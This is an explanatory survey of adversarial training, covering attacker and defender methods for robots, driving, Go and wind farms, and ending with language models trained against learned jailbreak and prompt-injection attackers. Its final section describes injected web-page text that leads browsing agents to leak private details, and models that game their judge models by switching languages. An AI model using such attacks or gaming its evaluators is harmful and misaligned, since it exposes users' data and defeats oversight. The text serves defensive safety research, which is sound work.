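PAIRED's adversary is trained on the gap between two learners' returns, which can be far from the true regret. If the antagonist also earns only 2 in the hard maze above, the estimated regret there falls from 8 to 0. The adversary then gets a higher reward for the easy maze, where the antagonist earns 10 and the agent 9. The estimate misses any weakness that both learners share, even one that a better policy could easily avoid.

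Luck can distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose each learner earns 10 or 0 in a maze with equal probability, purely by chance. Over four episodes, the antagonist's best return averages about 9.4 and the agent's mean return averages 5. The estimated regret is therefore about 4.4 even though neither learner is better, so the adversary is rewarded for building mazes that depend on luck. Dennis and colleagues use the best-minus-average formula because they found that it reduced noise in the adversary's reward.

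The paper proves that the agent minimises the largest regret if the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly make their best reply to the agent. Without that coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The paper does not prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

Even when regret is computed exactly, minimising the largest regret may not maximise the agent's worst return. The same limitation applies to Huang and colleagues' regret-based adversary. Suppose the best possible returns in two environments are 10 and 4. A policy that earns 4 in both has a largest regret of 6, and one that earns 9 and 3 has a largest regret of 1. Minimising the largest regret selects the second policy, although its worst return is 3 rather than 4.

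### ADV-0: staying close to real traffic

An adversary in a driving simulator can always cause a crash by steering straight into the agent's car, but few real drivers do this. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) limits the adversary to plausible behaviour. Its method, ADV-0, starts with a model G₀ of how traffic normally moves, and trains a second model G to produce another vehicle's path Y in a given scene:

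$$\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\big[-J(\pi,Y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_0)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad G^*(Y)\propto G_0(Y)\,e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

J is the agent's return when the other vehicle follows path Y, and the temperature τ sets the penalty for unusual behaviour. This is the same reweighting as with exponential utility, with 1/τ in place of β. Suppose ordinary driving has probability 0.99 and gives the agent a return of 50, while a sudden cut-in has probability 0.01 and gives it a return of 10. With τ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of the cut-in to about 36 per cent.

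In each scene, G proposes several paths. Simulating them all would be slow, so the program scores each one by comparing it geometrically with the agent's recent paths. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those from full simulation. The program then forms pairs of clearly different paths and trains G to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely. The agent trains on paths drawn from the same proposals, with harmful ones more likely to be drawn.

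The experiments used recorded road scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. The table shows crash rates in per cent, averaged over six learning algorithms with five seeds each. CAT is an earlier method whose adversary aims only for collisions.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | Mean of five tests | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 38.7 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 28.7 | 40.1 |
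| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 42.3 |
| ADV-0, traffic model not updated | 16.7 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 46.1 |

ADV-0 lowered the crash rate both in ordinary recorded traffic and under attack, including attacks from adversaries it had not trained with. On rare, dangerous scenes held out from the recordings, its agents had near misses in 63 per cent of scenes when the other traffic could react, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for agents trained on recorded traffic. The improvement is large, but the agents are still very unsafe drivers. The best value of τ in the sampling step was 0.1. Much lower values probably overwhelmed the agent early in training, and a value of 5 made the method resemble domain randomisation.

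The paper also proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic, but the bound is too loose to certify a driver. It subtracts a penalty of

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_0)]}$$

from the return under attack, where V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, the penalty exceeds V_max unless the divergence is below about 0.00005, which would leave the adversary almost no room to differ from normal traffic.

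### Adversaries that are also teammates

In a cooperative task, the agent's environment includes a partner who shares its reward. An adversary in the partner's role can minimise that reward by refusing to cooperate, so that the agent cannot succeed whatever it does, as in an unsolvable maze. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage because the adversary also minimises its own reward.

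Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The adversary also has a third action that gives both players −1. An unconstrained adversary always takes the third action, and the agent learns nothing. The constraint rules out that action because it is never a best response. The adversary can still play right against an agent that always plays left, since right is the best response to a partner who plays right. The agent's most robust policy is then to toss a coin, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 against every partner that meets the constraint. In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing, because hurting the agent is already the adversary's best response.

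Rational Policy Gradient approximates the constraint with an additional learner, the manipulator. The adversary never trains to harm the agent. It trains to earn as much as possible with the manipulator as its partner, and the manipulator chooses its own behaviour so that the habits the adversary picks up will suit the agent badly. If φ stands for the adversary's weights, m for the manipulator's, and U for the shared reward, then

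$$\varphi'=\varphi+\eta\,\nabla_{\varphi}U(\varphi,m),\qquad m\leftarrow m-\eta'\,\nabla_{m}U(\varphi',\text{agent})$$

The manipulator differentiates through the adversary's learning step, much as a Stackelberg leader differentiates through the follower's response. The adversary also trains briefly with the agent, so that it does not fail just because it has never encountered the agent.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a game where two players collect coins and earn a reward of 1 if they then show the same colour. They froze each agent and trained new attackers to play as its partner. The table gives the agent's average reward.

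| Agent's training | In training | Unconstrained attacker | Constrained, minimises reward | Constrained, maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED with the constraint | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unconstrained attacker reduces every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results provide no information about the agents. Results from the constrained attackers do distinguish between the agents, and only the attacker that maximises regret exposes a particular weakness in the self-trained agent. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a constrained attacker cut a self-trained agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the attacker had learned to move counterclockwise.

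Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversary ends up satisfying the constraint. Their gradients are noisy and need large batches, and adding manipulators made training about three times slower in one comparison. The constraint also limits the protection, because it assumes that every partner is competent at working with someone. This excludes a teammate that has broken down or is trying to make the task fail.

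## Training against several adversaries, and facing new ones

Most of the methods so far train the agent against one adversary. That would be enough if training reached an exact saddle point, where the agent's guarantee covers every adversary within the budget. Training rarely reaches one, so an agent may withstand the adversary it trained with and still fail against another of the same strength. Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this failure in 2020 and proposed training against a small population of adversaries instead.

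### Wind from the north or the south

Their example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary's policy is deterministic, the wind in a given state always comes from the same side, and the robot learns to lean against it. When the wind stops or changes sides, leaning the same way can make the robot fall.

A Gaussian adversary is little better, because it draws a new force at every step. The robot can still lean against the average force if the spread is narrow, and the pushes mostly cancel if it is wide. For example, if a wind with one unit of force picks its side at random at each step, the net push over 100 steps is typically about 10 units, compared with 100 for a steady wind. The robot therefore never has to prepare for a strong wind that keeps blowing from a side it cannot predict. To learn that, it needs to train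 against a mixture of whole policies, with one adversary that always blows from the north and another that always blows from the south.

The population method, called RAP (robustness via adversary populations), works as follows.

1. Create n adversaries with different random starting weights.
2. Before each episode, pick one of them with equal probability and let it interfere for the whole episode.
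3. After a batch of episodes, update the agent on all of them, and update each adversary on the episodes in which it took part.

In symbols, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\nu_i)$$

This formula doesn't reward the adversaries for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep them different. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by attacking from a different direction.

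If every adversary found its best response, all n terms would equal the same worst-case return, and the formula would reduce to the original objective with one adversary. A population can therefore help only by changing how training proceeds. Adversaries with different starting points are less likely to all get stuck on weak attacks, and a population can keep exposing the agent to several equally harmful attacks at once.

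### Swapping the adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues used adversaries that add their own motor commands to the agent's, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. They trained agents from different random seeds, then paired each agent with the adversaries from every other seed for 20 episodes. Agents trained against one adversary earned far lower returns against adversaries from other seeds than the high returns they earned against their own. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against all the adversaries they faced.

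The swap test alone does not prove that the second group was more robust, because three weak adversaries would produce the same pattern. Tests without an adversary provide stronger evidence. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction of individual body parts in eight ways the agents had not encountered, giving some parts the highest value in a chosen range and the rest the lowest. The table shows average returns over the eight tests, with ten seeds per method.

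| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On Hopper, agents trained against three adversaries earned almost as much on average as agents trained with domain randomisation, but their results varied far more between tests. In five of the eight tests, the population-trained agents earned about 2,200 and the domain-randomised agents about 1,600. In the other three, the population-trained agents earned about 600, hardly more than agents trained without an adversary, while the domain-randomised agents still earned about 1,700. All three of these tests lowered the friction of the floor, but so did one test in which the population-trained agents did well. A designer who cares about the worst case would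 choose domain randomisation here.

The result on HalfCheetah is the reverse. Domain randomisation scored far below ordinary training, even on the range of masses and frictions it had trained on (3,864 against 5,659). Its agents did much better at low friction than elsewhere in the range. The averaging objective cannot fully explain the low score, because ordinary training found policies with a higher average over the same range. The randomised training must therefore have failed to optimise its own objective. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

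A single adversary helped little in another set of tests, which varied mass and friction together. On Hopper, it lowered the average return from 1,182 to 1,094, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues had better results with one adversary because they chose by hand where its forces acted.

### Why the gains stop at about three

On Hopper, robustness rose up to three adversaries and then tended to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven because their machines ran out of memory. They kept the total number of simulated steps constant, so with eleven adversaries, each learned from only about an eleventh of the episodes. The agent may have learned to exploit adversaries that had barely trained, which could explain the decline, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this by giving the adversaries more data. *DiffFP* (2025),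 a study of learning in competitive games, describes the same problem in population methods generally, where a limited budget for each best response fills the population with under-trained policies.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, offer another explanation. Small disturbances to the motors may allow only a few distinct strategies, so that three adversaries already cover most of them. More simulation would help if the adversaries are under-trained, but not if no different attacks are left to find.

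It is also unclear why a population helps. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that it may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or that having more adversaries makes it more likely that at least one is strong. To distinguish these explanations, they propose giving a single adversary a random number as an extra input. If it received one number at the start of each episode, it could blow from the north for some numbers and from the south for others. If this adversary worked as well as three, mixing strategies would be the likely reason a population helps.

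### Adversarial herds

Averaging over the whole population lets weak adversaries dilute the effect of strong ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, therefore train the agent against only the most harmful few. Their method, ROLAH, keeps ten adversaries that push on the robot's body, as in the 2017 method. In each iteration, the program measures the agent's return against all ten and updates only the three that do the most harm. It then measures the return against all ten again and trains the agent against the three that are now most harmful.

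Dong and colleagues froze each finished agent and trained new attackers against it from ten random seeds. The table gives the agents' normalised returns, where higher is better.

| Task and update rule | One adversary | Ten, average | Ten, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
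| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Training on the worst three did better than averaging in every row, and better than a single adversary in all but one. The exception was PPO on Hopper, where a single adversary did as well and its results varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.009 against 0.24). Results also varied widely elsewhere. On HalfCheetah with TRPO, the scores were 0.52 ± 0.21 for the worst three and 0.24 ± 0.36 for averaging. Ranking the adversaries also takes extra episodes against all ten, twice per iteration.

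When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries on Hopper instead of only the worst three, the return against new attackers fell from 0.84 to 0.63. These agents did badly even against the worst adversary in their own herd. Leaving the other seven adversaries unchanged may help because it preserves attacks the agent would otherwise stop practising against.

The theory behind the herd is less convincing. Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over the worst three adversaries makes the agent less pessimistic, because the agent stops concentrating on a single unlikely disaster. The averaging makes a difference only while the adversaries are stuck on different attacks. If all ten found that disaster, the worst three would be identical and the agent would be just as pessimistic.

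One of their theorems concerns a herd of fixed adversaries that are sufficiently different from one another. It shows that an accuracy of ε requires at least a number of adversaries proportional to 1/ε, but not that this many are enough. Another theorem covers adversaries drawn at random, and assumes that the chance of drawing one within a distance ε of the worst adversary is at least proportional to ε. In a space with d dimensions, this chance normally shrinks like ε^d, which is far smaller than ε for a neural network with thousands of weights.

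### Opponents that win by lying down

All these adversaries disturb the agent through powers the designer gave them. A real attacker often has no such powers and can act only as another participant in the same environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Adversarial Policies*, using pairs of simulated humanoid robots playing zero-sum games. Other researchers had trained the agents for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which each robot practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze these agents and trained attackers against them for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long.

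In one game, the agent has to run past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The trained attacker stopped it in 86 per cent, while it lay on the ground in a contorted position and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 per cent of these games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

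To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's movements by fixing that part of the agent's input at a typical starting position. With the opponent hidden, the agent won 99 per cent of its games against the same attacker, but lost 78 per cent against an ordinary blocker, which was worse than before. The attacker had therefore won by moving its body into positions that disrupted the agent's network. This is in effect an attack on observations, but the attacker can change what the agent sees only by moving.

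Attacks were less successful when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids in a sumo game. The attacker controls fewer joints there, so it can manipulate less of what the agent observes. In the humanoid game, a player that falls loses, so the attacker cannot win by lying down. One attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead, and in 88 per cent of games its opponent fell over while trying to tackle it. Similar attackers won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other agents, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

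The obvious defence is to train the agent against its attacker. In the blocking game this reduced the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but an agent trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the defended agents, and these won at least as often as the original had, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the new attackers needed physical contact.

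### Larger populations against new attackers

Czempin and Gleave tested whether a population of opponents would solve this problem. They trained one agent against up to 80 opponents and, unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, gave every opponent as many training steps as the agent. With n opponents, training therefore takes n + 1 times as many steps as the agent itself uses. They then measured how long a new attacker had to train before it could beat the frozen agent.

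In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam, attackers beat self-play agents on average after fewer than 15 million training steps, although the agents had trained for 25 million. Attackers needed almost twice as long against agents trained with a population of 80 opponents, a small gain for about 80 times as much training. With further training, attackers eventually beat the population-trained agents too, whereas those facing self-play agents got worse on average after 20 million steps. Some self-play agents were hard to beat from the start, and attacks on the others were unstable.

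In the second game, Simple Push, an aggressor tries to keep a defender away from a landmark without knowing which of two landmarks matters. Two training opponents were enough to make the aggressor much more robust, and 16 were no better. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Their attacks on this game failed until they added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols didn't affect movement or reward, so a perfect player would have ignored them, but the attacker used them to confuse the agent.

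Populations of adversaries have also been useful when the opponents are only partly hostile. Czempin and Gleave describe Adversarially Robust Control, a 2021 method by Kuutti and colleagues that trains a driving policy against several cars at once. The cars can cause only collisions that the policy could have prevented, and an extra penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded driving it first learned from.

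### Nine rounds of defence in Go

The agents in these experiments were arguably not very good. Go provides a harder test, since its best programs play far better than any human and an opponent can only place stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting it surround some of the attacker's stones with a ring, then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts can learn this "cyclic" attack and use it without a computer.

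Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to remove the weakness. Their main experiment resembles the 2017 loop, but with long phases and a strong agent. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

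The defence worked against attacks used in its training. With a moderate amount of search (the number of positions the program examines before a move), each version quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it trained with, and it also beat the earlier attackers. But when Tseng and colleagues froze the final version and continued training the attacker, the attacker won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also trained a separate attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on training the defended program. This attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

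The training gave some protection. At 4,096 positions per move, the separate attacker won only 4 per cent of games, and training it further did not improve its win rate. The original attack had carried over to high levels of search much more easily. A user who runs more search is therefore safer against an attacker with little compute, though the 42 per cent result shows that a more persistent attacker can still succeed.

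All the attackers from the nine rounds, and the separate one, used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, since the same defence works each time. KataGo learned to handle the variants in its training games without learning the general rule. Training does not push an attacker to find more variants once one wins, so each round exposed KataGo to only a small share of the possible variants. More rounds would take a lot of computation, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

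Two more defences failed. KataGo's developer had the program start a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program beat the original attacker, but a new attacker won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, again at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the error. An attacker beat the new program in 78 per cent of games.

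KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the network alone removes the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about faster ways of finding varied attacks and training methods that maintain a population of strategies.

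The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a neural network that diagnoses errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training reduced a learned attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point.

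### Successive and simultaneous training on a wind farm

If old attacks can return and new ones keep appearing, the order in which an agent faces its adversaries may matter. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three schedules on a simulated wind farm with two turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind for the one behind, so a controller can sometimes raise total power by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which steers the slow air aside. The agent's reward is the percentage change in power compared with no steering.

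The adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. It can shift the wind direction by up to 10 degrees and the wind speed by up to 4 m/s. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds, much like the persistent perturbations that Liang and colleagues studied. Quick and colleagues trained the agents in three ways.

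- In the successive schedule, called Arms Race, each new agent trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary trains against that agent.
- In the zoo schedule, each new agent trains against all earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, with equal probability.
- In the simultaneous schedule, one agent and one adversary learn together throughout.

Within each schedule, they tested every agent against every adversary, and also with clean readings and with random noise. Simultaneous training settled into a state where the adversary dominated the agent. Agents from the zoo schedule did best with clean readings and random noise for most of training, but after the eighth iteration they too stopped performing well with clean readings. Successive training produced the most forgetting. One agent could no longer cope with random noise, and another no longer worked with clean readings.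 The adversaries also forgot, and later ones from both the successive and zoo schedules did less damage to a conventional controller than the first had.

Quick and colleagues then selected the best agent and the most harmful adversary from each schedule and tested them against one another. The agent from successive training did best. Even in its worst case it produced 7.9 per cent more power than no steering, while an agent trained only on random noise lost 39 per cent. When one adversary made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero, the noise-trained agent responded with turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. The successively trained agent gained nearly 16 per cent against the same adversary.

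This result is surprising, since the zoo was meant to prevent the forgetting that occurs in successive training. One possible reason is that the zoo gives equal time to early, weak adversaries, a dilution the herd method tries to avoid. But the comparison is inconclusive. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training seeds and would almost certainly change with different ones. They also chose the winning agent by its average score against the adversaries, from a series whose performance rose and fell between iterations. The final test used only the selected adversaries, which might not include one trained against the winner. In the full table for successive training, the adversaries usually beat the agents they had trained against.

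## Language models trained against a learned attacker

An adversary can also attack with text. In a jailbreak, a user words a forbidden request so that a language model complies with it. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in web pages or emails that the model reads while working as an agent. Papers on the subject call the targeted model the defender and the adversary the attacker. A third model, the judge, usually supplies the reward for an answer, since there is no physics engine to compute it.

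### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single network plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Each round starts from a seed, a plainly worded request from the public WildJailbreak collection. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless.

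1. The attacker rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender reads the rewritten prompt and answers it.
3. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The program computes both rewards and updates the network.

Both players reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it refuses when it should. If both amounts are 1, the rewards for the main outcomes are as follows.

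| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If half the prompts are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. If every prompt were harmful, refusing everything would be a perfect strategy.

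The update rule is a variant of PPO without a critic. It normalises rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found essential because one network plays both roles and receives opposite signals. Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate in an instruction-following test fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Mixing in ordinary examples written by the original model raised it to 38.1 per cent.

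### What replaces the force limit

An attack made of text has no magnitude to cap, so designers limit the attacker in other ways, such as checking that a rewritten prompt stays faithful to its seed prompt. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a bonus if the rewrite of a harmful seed is still harmful, or the rewrite of a harmless seed is still harmless. AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. It always ranks a rewrite that changes the seed's meaning below one that keeps it.

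A penalty for unusual text also limits the attacker, in the same form as the penalty that kept ADV-0's simulated drivers close to real traffic. The attacker loses reward for prompts that its starting model would rarely write, and a coefficient β, which corresponds to ADV-0's temperature, sets the size of the penalty. AdvGame sets β to 0.1, so raising a prompt's reward by 1 multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The attacker can therefore move far from ordinary prompts, but it cannot learn to write strings of random characters because the starting model almost never writes them. Paulus and colleagues accept this restriction and aim only at attacks in readable language.

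AdvGame also avoids zero-sum payoffs. If the attacker earned the negative of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker instead earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. By contrast, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives the two players complementary rewards based on a judge's score of 1 to 5 for each answer, and argues that this strict opposition stabilises training.

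### A guarantee that depends on the judge

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. Their judge gives −1 to an unsafe answer and at least 0 to a safe one, and they assume that a refusal never scores below 0. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1 each time. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

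The argument applies to a defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If answers are random, it shows only that the expected score is not negative, and the defender may still sometimes answer unsafely. For example, a defender that gives an unsafe answer, scored −1, one time in ten and otherwise scores 0.5 has an expected score of 0.35.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give is then safe, provided that a safe fallback always exists. However, this condition nearly assumes the safety result it is used to prove. The defender reads the prompt before it answers, so its best answer does not depend on the attacker's strategy, unless harmful and harmless seeds can lead to the same prompt. The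 attacker matters because training cannot cover every prompt, and a good attacker finds those that the defender still answers badly.

Neither theorem proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say so, and Wen and colleagues only approximate their equilibrium by training the players in turn, as in the 2017 loop.

Both theorems also define safety by the judge's score. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues warn that an imperfect reward model can become a single point of failure, and they look for cases where the language model and the reward model fail together. Joint training is poorly suited to finding such cases, because if the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no signal to stop giving it.

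The players can also exploit the judge. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set the defender's reward to zero if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because switching languages was an easy way to evade their judge. Paulus and colleagues have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately. Switching to separate scores raised the share of successful attacks from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench, a standard collection of attack prompts, and from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent on WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

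Changing which networks generate the training text had an even larger effect. AdvGame samples prompts and answers from running averages of the two players' weights, which change more smoothly than the latest weights. Without the averages, the two figures rose to 19.9 and 49.5 per cent. This suggests that instability can do as much damage in text games as with robots.

Some evidence suggests that Self-RedTeam's improvement does not come only from exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it still improved on tests scored by WildGuard.

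### Agents that read hostile pages

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to a simulated web browser. Its system, ARLAS, gives the agent a task, such as booking a flight, and invented private details, such as a password. At each step the attacker adds text to the page at a random line, and the agent then chooses an action such as clicking a button or filling in a field. A program checks whether the agent has typed any of the private details, so this game needs no judge model.

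| How the episode ends | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | −1 | +1 |
| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The last row is not zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum. That row gives the attacker no credit for merely obstructing the agent and stops the agent from staying safe by doing nothing.

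Both players first imitate successful episodes from larger models, because untrained players rarely succeed at either job. They then train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several episodes of the same task and reinforces the actions from episodes that scored above the group's average. The agent faces attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, like the agents in the wind farm's zoo schedule. The attacker trains only against the newest agent.

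With Gemma 3 12B as the starting model, the final attacker obtained private details from the original model in 55 per cent of episodes and from the ARLAS agent in 34 per cent. An agent trained only against the latest attacker leaked them in 41 per cent. With no attack, the ARLAS agent completed 56 per cent of tasks and the original model 38 per cent. Practice alone explains this gain, since an agent trained without an attacker completed 59 per cent.

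The benefit did not carry over well. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks and attacks, the attack success rate fell only from 6.3 to 5.4 per cent. With Qwen3 14B, which was already hard to attack, the final attacker succeeded more often against the fully trained agent (17 per cent) than against the original model (12 per cent).

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more freedom by letting it write the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3-8B, and the attacker first learns to write valid tasks from about 20,000 examples. A larger model then scores each of the defender's attempts +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average total over several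 attempts. One drawback of adding the two scores is that a defender that finishes the job but does something unsafe on the way gets 0, the same as one that safely does nothing useful.

If every attempt at a task fails, the attacker earns its maximum reward but the defender learns nothing, because GRPO only compares attempts with one another. A force adversary that always topples the robot causes the same problem. AgentSafeEvo therefore weights each task's updates by how much the defender's rewards vary. If σᵢ is their standard deviation on task i and σ̄ is the average over tasks written from the same seed, the weight is

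$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|}$$

where λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the attacker writes two tasks. The defender scores −2 on all four attempts at one, and −2 twice and +2 twice on the other. The standard deviations are 0 and 2, so the weights are 1 − λ and 1 + λ, and both players learn more from the task that the defender sometimes solves. On Agent-SafetyBench, a test of agents' behaviour in varied environments, this weighting lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.9 to 17.8 per cent.

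### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Five of these groups compared joint training with training against fixed attacks or a fixed attacker network. The last three columns give attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| System and starting model | Test | What stayed fixed | Original model | Fixed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | A set of prompts | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
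| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | An attacker trained only in the output format | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | A trained attacker | 70.1 | 12.7 | 19.8 |
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | ARLAS's final attacker | An attacker network that searches for better prompts | 55 | 39 | 34 |
| AgentSafeEvo without weighting, Qwen3-8B | Agent-SafetyBench | A trained attacker | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 |

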